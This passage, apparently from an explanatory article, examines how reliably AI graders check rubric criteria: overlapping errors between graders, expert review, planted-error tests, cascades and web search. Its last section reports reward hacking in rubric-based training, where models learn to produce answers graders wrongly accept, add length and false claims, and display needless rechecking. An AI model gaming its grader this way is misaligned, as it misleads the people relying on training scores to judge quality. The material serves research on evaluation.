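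Shared training could also explain the shared mistakes. Decider's developers built it on an open Qwen model, and their published code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna, to label some of its training examples. The training data for Jev and the language models is not public. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that they can't tell these explanations apart with their data. They propose giving the same criteria to untrained people. If those people made the same "mistakes", the wording of the criteria would be a more likely cause than the models' training.

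### Why RuVerBench seems to show the opposite

Peng and colleagues reported much lower overlap on RuVerBench, the benchmark of research reports and coding records. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. Peng and colleagues call this surprisingly low and conclude that mistakes depend more on the grader than on the difficulty of the criterion.

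They don't define the overlap, but the usual measure divides the errors two graders share by all the errors either of them made. This gives a much lower figure than the share of one grader's errors that the other repeats. If two graders each make 100 errors and share 28, each repeats 28% of the other's errors, but the overlap is 28 out of 172, or 16%.

If Peng and colleagues used that measure, their figures convert roughly as follows. The calculation assumes the three graders are equally accurate and estimates their error rate from their balanced accuracy.

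| Material | Reported overlap | Implied share of errors repeated | Share expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 16.1% | about 28% | about 7% |
| Coding records | 20.6% | about 34% | about 13% |

The graders therefore repeated one another's errors two and a half to four times as often as chance would predict. The excess is about 21 percentage points on both kinds of material, within the range that Rao and Callison-Burch found for all of Jev's errors on most panels, though their baseline also accounts for shared strictness, so the two excesses aren't directly comparable. The low overlap is still useful to a developer, because another leading grader would avoid about two thirds or more of one grader's mistakes, but it doesn't mean the errors are independent.

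Much of the remaining difference from 96% comes from which items were counted. Peng and colleagues counted all errors, including careless ones that another grader is unlikely to repeat, while the 96% covers only a classifier's most confident errors. They also removed ambiguous criteria and rechecked every human disagreement, so fewer of their "shared errors" should be faults in the labels. The graders also differed, since RuVerBench used each company's leading models at the time.

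RuVerBench could also help answer this question. GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax 2.1 produced its coding records, and the graders included GLM-5.1 and newer GPT and Kimi models. Peng and colleagues found that graders ranked similarly whichever model had produced the records, with rank correlations from 0.78 to 0.89. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend on any one model's records, but a grader could still miss more faults in its own records than in other models' records without changing rank.

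The human labels could be used to compare directly how often GLM-5.1 wrongly passes unmet criteria in its own answers and in those of the other three models. The coding records contain only 145 unmet criteria, or about 36 per model if evenly spread, so only a large difference would show up clearly.

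## Who or what can check the grader?

If a second model checks the grader, someone has to check the second model too, and the same is true of a third. The chain of checks can end only with something that doesn't depend on another model's opinion, such as a source that someone has read or an error that someone planted. A check should therefore be judged by the information it adds. A second model that was trained on much the same text and is given the same answer may add very little.

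### Experts also miss errors

An expert with sources adds real information, but only about the errors they notice, and long answers are tiring to check. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) measured how much people miss in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, medical students, AI researchers and GPT-5 marked whether each section of an answer contained an error. Medical experts and fact-checkers then separately ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of which had received conflicting verdicts.

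| First verdict from | Share of errors found | Share of flags upheld |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator | 20–21% | 75–87% |
| GPT-5 | 71–80% | 90% |

(The ranges depend on whether the medical experts or the fact-checkers made the rulings.)

Both rows overstate the share of errors found, because an error that everyone missed never reached the people making the rulings. GPT-5's flags also helped decide which sections those people saw. When the researchers ran GPT-5 again, its new verdicts were less accurate, but it still caught far more errors than one person did.

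The annotators unanimously marked an error in only six sections. If those had been the standard instead of the rulings, only 2% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as correct. But GPT-5 couldn't replace the annotators, because it passed 173 sections in which the medical experts found errors, most of which had been flagged by at least one annotator.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that specialists struggle to check research reports even in their own fields. PhD-level specialists checked claims in reports on questions they had proposed themselves. The researchers hid 143 claims with known labels among the others, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right. The specialists then read the verdicts and evidence from a model that had searched the web, and reconsidered the claims where its verdicts differed from theirs.

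| Before the review | Claims | Specialists right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists handled the disputes well, accepting 80% of the model's good corrections and rejecting 83% of its bad ones. Two more rounds with stronger models raised the specialists' accuracy to 90.9%. But the first round fixed none of the 16 claims that the specialists and the model had both got wrong, because only disagreements triggered a review.

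The researchers had also made an unusually high share of the hidden claims false, 120 of 143, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 84%. The specialists' initial score was low mostly because they had accepted false claims, and simply becoming more suspicious would have raised it.

### How to settle a disputed verdict

Someone has to decide who is right when an expert and a grader disagree, and it is easy to favour one side by accident. In the study by Cecil and Freedman, medical experts read comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before making their final ruling, and some then marked errors they hadn't seen at first. A comment can point out a real mistake, but a persuasive wrong comment can mislead the expert. Another expert might also rule differently. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both judged, and two fact-checkers agreed on only 67% of theirs.

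*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents write software documentation, reports that its grader matched human verdicts on 93.9% of 330 criteria. The paper discloses that one of its authors settled the disagreements in those human verdicts. The figure may well be about right, but an outsider who didn't know the grader's verdicts would have been a better choice for that role.

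Reviewing only the disputes also makes a grader look better than it is. When Huang and colleagues tested their fact-checking system on an existing dataset, it matched 82% of the published labels. Experts then relabelled disputed claims without knowing which label was the system's, and often sided with the system, which raised its estimated accuracy to 93%. Hiding the source of the labels was a good precaution, but the review left out the claims on which the system and the published labels agreed. OpenAI's review of its fact-checking grader left out such claims too. If both labels were wrong on 5% of the claims Huang and colleagues left out, their system's accuracy would be about 89%.

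A fairer review would mix in a random sample of verdicts that both sides agreed on, present each side's evidence in the same format and require each ruling to cite a passage. It should also allow for errors in the rubric. In *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for training models with rubrics, experts sort disagreements by whether the error is in the answer, the grader's verdict, the rubric for that question or the general criterion behind it. If a rubric contains an outdated maximum dose, retraining the grader to agree with the expert would leave the mistake in the rubric.

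### Planting errors on purpose

Planted errors avoid most of these disputes because the person who planted them knows where they are. A typical test works like this:

1. Take a claim that a source clearly supports, such as "In Japan, dial 119 for an ambulance".
2. Change one detail to make it false, for example by replacing 119 with 110.
3. Confirm with the source that the new version is wrong.
4. Hide it among unaltered claims and see which ones the grader flags.

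The unaltered claims are necessary because without them, a grader that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The method takes little work because the researcher only has to confirm one change instead of checking a whole report. Huang and colleagues based their changes on mistakes they had seen real systems make, such as citing the wrong paper, reversing cause and effect, or drawing a conclusion broader than the evidence supports.

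Planted errors may still be easier to catch than natural ones. A changed number can contradict another sentence in the answer. More importantly, a planted error usually contradicts what models have learned, while a natural error may be something that the model and its grader both learned. A grader that has learned that Japanese ambulances cost money could easily catch the wrong phone number and still accept the false claim about the cost. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a grader will catch false claims that it and the model both learned.

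One way to test this would be to compare how often a grader catches planted errors with how often it catches natural ones. The benchmark built by Huang and colleagues could be used for this, since it contains 120 planted errors and roughly 135 natural ones. But natural errors would seem easier to catch than they are, because the benchmark includes only those that someone has already found. A harder test would plant false claims that several models have made in other answers, after checking each claim against a source.

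### Does a second model find what the first one missed?

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them in fresh sessions, without the original conversation, and so did three models from other companies, the strongest of which was GPT-5.4.

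| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

(One GPT-5.4 session failed, so the last row leaves out one piece. On the same 145 errors, the mixed pair found 82.)

The mixed pair did significantly better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model or because it was a better reviewer.

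Claude found 56 errors in its first review and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have been missed by both models, but the actual number was 65. The second model was therefore less useful than its own score suggests, perhaps because some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

The comparison may also be unfair to Claude. Its three rounds of review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends heavily on which rounds are paired. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English. The program could also give credit for naming the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Claude also planted the errors, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes by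 accident.

A second review can't reduce the number of errors found, but it adds false alarms. About 70% of each model's comments didn't match a planted error, although some of these may have been about real faults that were already there.

### Passing on uncertain verdicts

A rubric needs one verdict per criterion, so a second grader has to replace or outvote the first. One common arrangement is a cascade, in which a cheap grader marks everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a more expensive one. Compared with using the expensive grader for everything, the change in accuracy is

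$$\Delta = \frac{a - b}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts. Among the verdicts that the cheap grader keeps, $a$ is the number that only the cheap grader gets right, and $b$ is the number that only the expensive one would have got right. If the cheap grader keeps 700 of 1,000 verdicts, with $a = 20$ and $b = 15$, the cascade is only half a percentage point more accurate than the expensive grader alone. If the two graders always made the same mistakes, $a$ and $b$ would both be zero, and the cascade would save money but be no more accurate than the expensive grader.

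Rao and Callison-Burch tested cascades in their study of classifiers and language models, whose errors overlapped heavily. When the second grader was one of the cheaper language models, the best cascade beat the best single grader by 2.7 percentage points. Even that figure is optimistic, because they chose the confidence threshold using the same verdicts they then scored. With more expensive language models, cascades gained at most 1.7 points over the best single grader at either price level.

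The results were worse when the researchers chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half. With this split, cascades starting with the classifier Jev did worse than the best single grader on six of the nine test panels in the main runs. On most panels, though, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half the cost.

On learners' essays, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on only 9.4% of the verdicts that the other classifier, Decider, got wrong, and on 52.8% of those Decider got right. Passing Decider's verdicts to Gemini would therefore often have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

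A jury has the same weakness, because graders that share a mistake will outvote the one that doesn't. None of the juries that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was significantly more accurate than its best member.

### Searching the web

A web search can add information that no model in the chain has learned, such as a maximum dose that changed last month. How much the search helps depends on how the grader uses the results. Huang and colleagues compared several fact-checking systems on claims from research reports, all running on the same model, GPT-4.1.

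| System | What it reads | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Short search extracts | 52.5% | 37.0% |
| SAFE | Short search extracts | 55.9% | 40.6% |
| GPT-Researcher | Material from repeated searches | 69.1% | 98.9% |
| DeepFact-Eval | Whole documents, with follow-up questions | 83.4% | 88.2% |

About 60% of the claims were supported, so accepting every claim would have scored higher than both VeriScore and SAFE. These systems often rejected true claims because no short extract was enough to confirm them. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and accepted most of the unsupported claims too. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, did much better, but its lead may be partly circular because the specialists had changed some of the test's labels because of its arguments.

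Huang and colleagues also had models review one another's verdicts and evidence. A weaker model reviewing a stronger one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that the evidence mattered more than the reviewer's skill.

Several pages that agree may be only one piece of evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that any page about it is right 80% of the time. One page supporting the claim raises the probability that it is true to 80%. Three independent pages raise it to about 98%, but three copies of the same press release leave it at 80%. A grader that counted those copies as independent pages would put the probability at about 98% instead of 80%.

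Pages written by language models are a more awkward problem. If a model wrongly writes in a travel guide that Japanese ambulances cost money, a grader that makes the same mistake can find the guide when it searches to check the claim, and cite it as proof. An entailment model wouldn't help, because it checks only whether the page supports the claim.

There is little direct evidence of how often copied or model-written pages mislead graders, but a search can lead back to a task's source. In an earlier version of *DOGBENCH* that allowed web access, agents found the original software change behind the task in 31% of runs, even though the researchers had hidden the project's identity. These agents were writing documentation, not grading it, but a grader could similarly find the page an answer was copied from and mistake it for independent confirmation. It is safer to trace each claim back to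 a law, dataset or study, and to count those instead of pages.

### When verdicts become training rewards

A check of the grader done before training can go out of date even if the grader never changes, because the model learns to produce more of the answers the grader wrongly accepts.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small model trained on medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained it with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with a panel of three leading models that were not used in training. On the model's medical answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria.

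At regular intervals during training, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, and the training score kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which an independent quality score rises, peaks and then falls while the training score keeps improving.

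A better grader solved only part of the problem because the rubrics were incomplete. When judging medical answers with the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Completeness had risen by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so longer answers tended to score better even as they accumulated false claims.

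These comparisons also rely on models, which may share blind spots, and the researchers trained only one model per setting. But the results are a good reason to recheck the answers themselves during training, as well as the grader's verdicts on the rubric.

Sometimes a grading problem is visible in the answers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary rubric rewards kept rewriting and rechecking its work in 48.1% of its attempts at competition maths problems. The rubric rewarded visible effort, whether or not it improved the answer. Tying each reward to a particular step reduced the figure to 26.5%.

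Other methods give the model fewer chances to exploit its grader. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check criteria wherever possible, so those checks don't depend on a model's judgment.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took a bigger risk in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They trained a Qwen model to write research plans and had a frozen copy of the original model score the plans using rubrics drawn from published papers. The copy's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped keeping pace, so the researchers used the version from step 100.

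They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the trained and original models, which took 225 hours. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, so the training had worked. But they usually found the original model's plans more feasible. Claude's grades had suggested a similar problem during training, when Claude marked the plans as less efficient in cost and effort while the self-grader marked them as more efficient.

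Three leading models also compared the plans, and their majority vote matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of the research goals (kappa 0.30). That is better than chance, but always choosing the trained model's plan would have matched individual experts about as often. GPT-5 alone agreed with the experts slightly more often, at 75.3%, though the margins of error overlap.

The models' majority verdict matched the experts' on only 45% to 46% of individual rubric criteria. The models usually agreed when the experts marked a criterion as not met, but rejected about two thirds of the criteria the experts marked as met. The experts often gave credit when an answer addressed a point imperfectly, so much of this gap may reflect different standards rather than mistakes.

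Claude could act as an outside check because it was stronger than the model being trained. A company training the most capable model has no stronger one to use. Goel and colleagues point out that human experts would then have to do the checking during development too. A grader also saves the fewest human labels in this situation.
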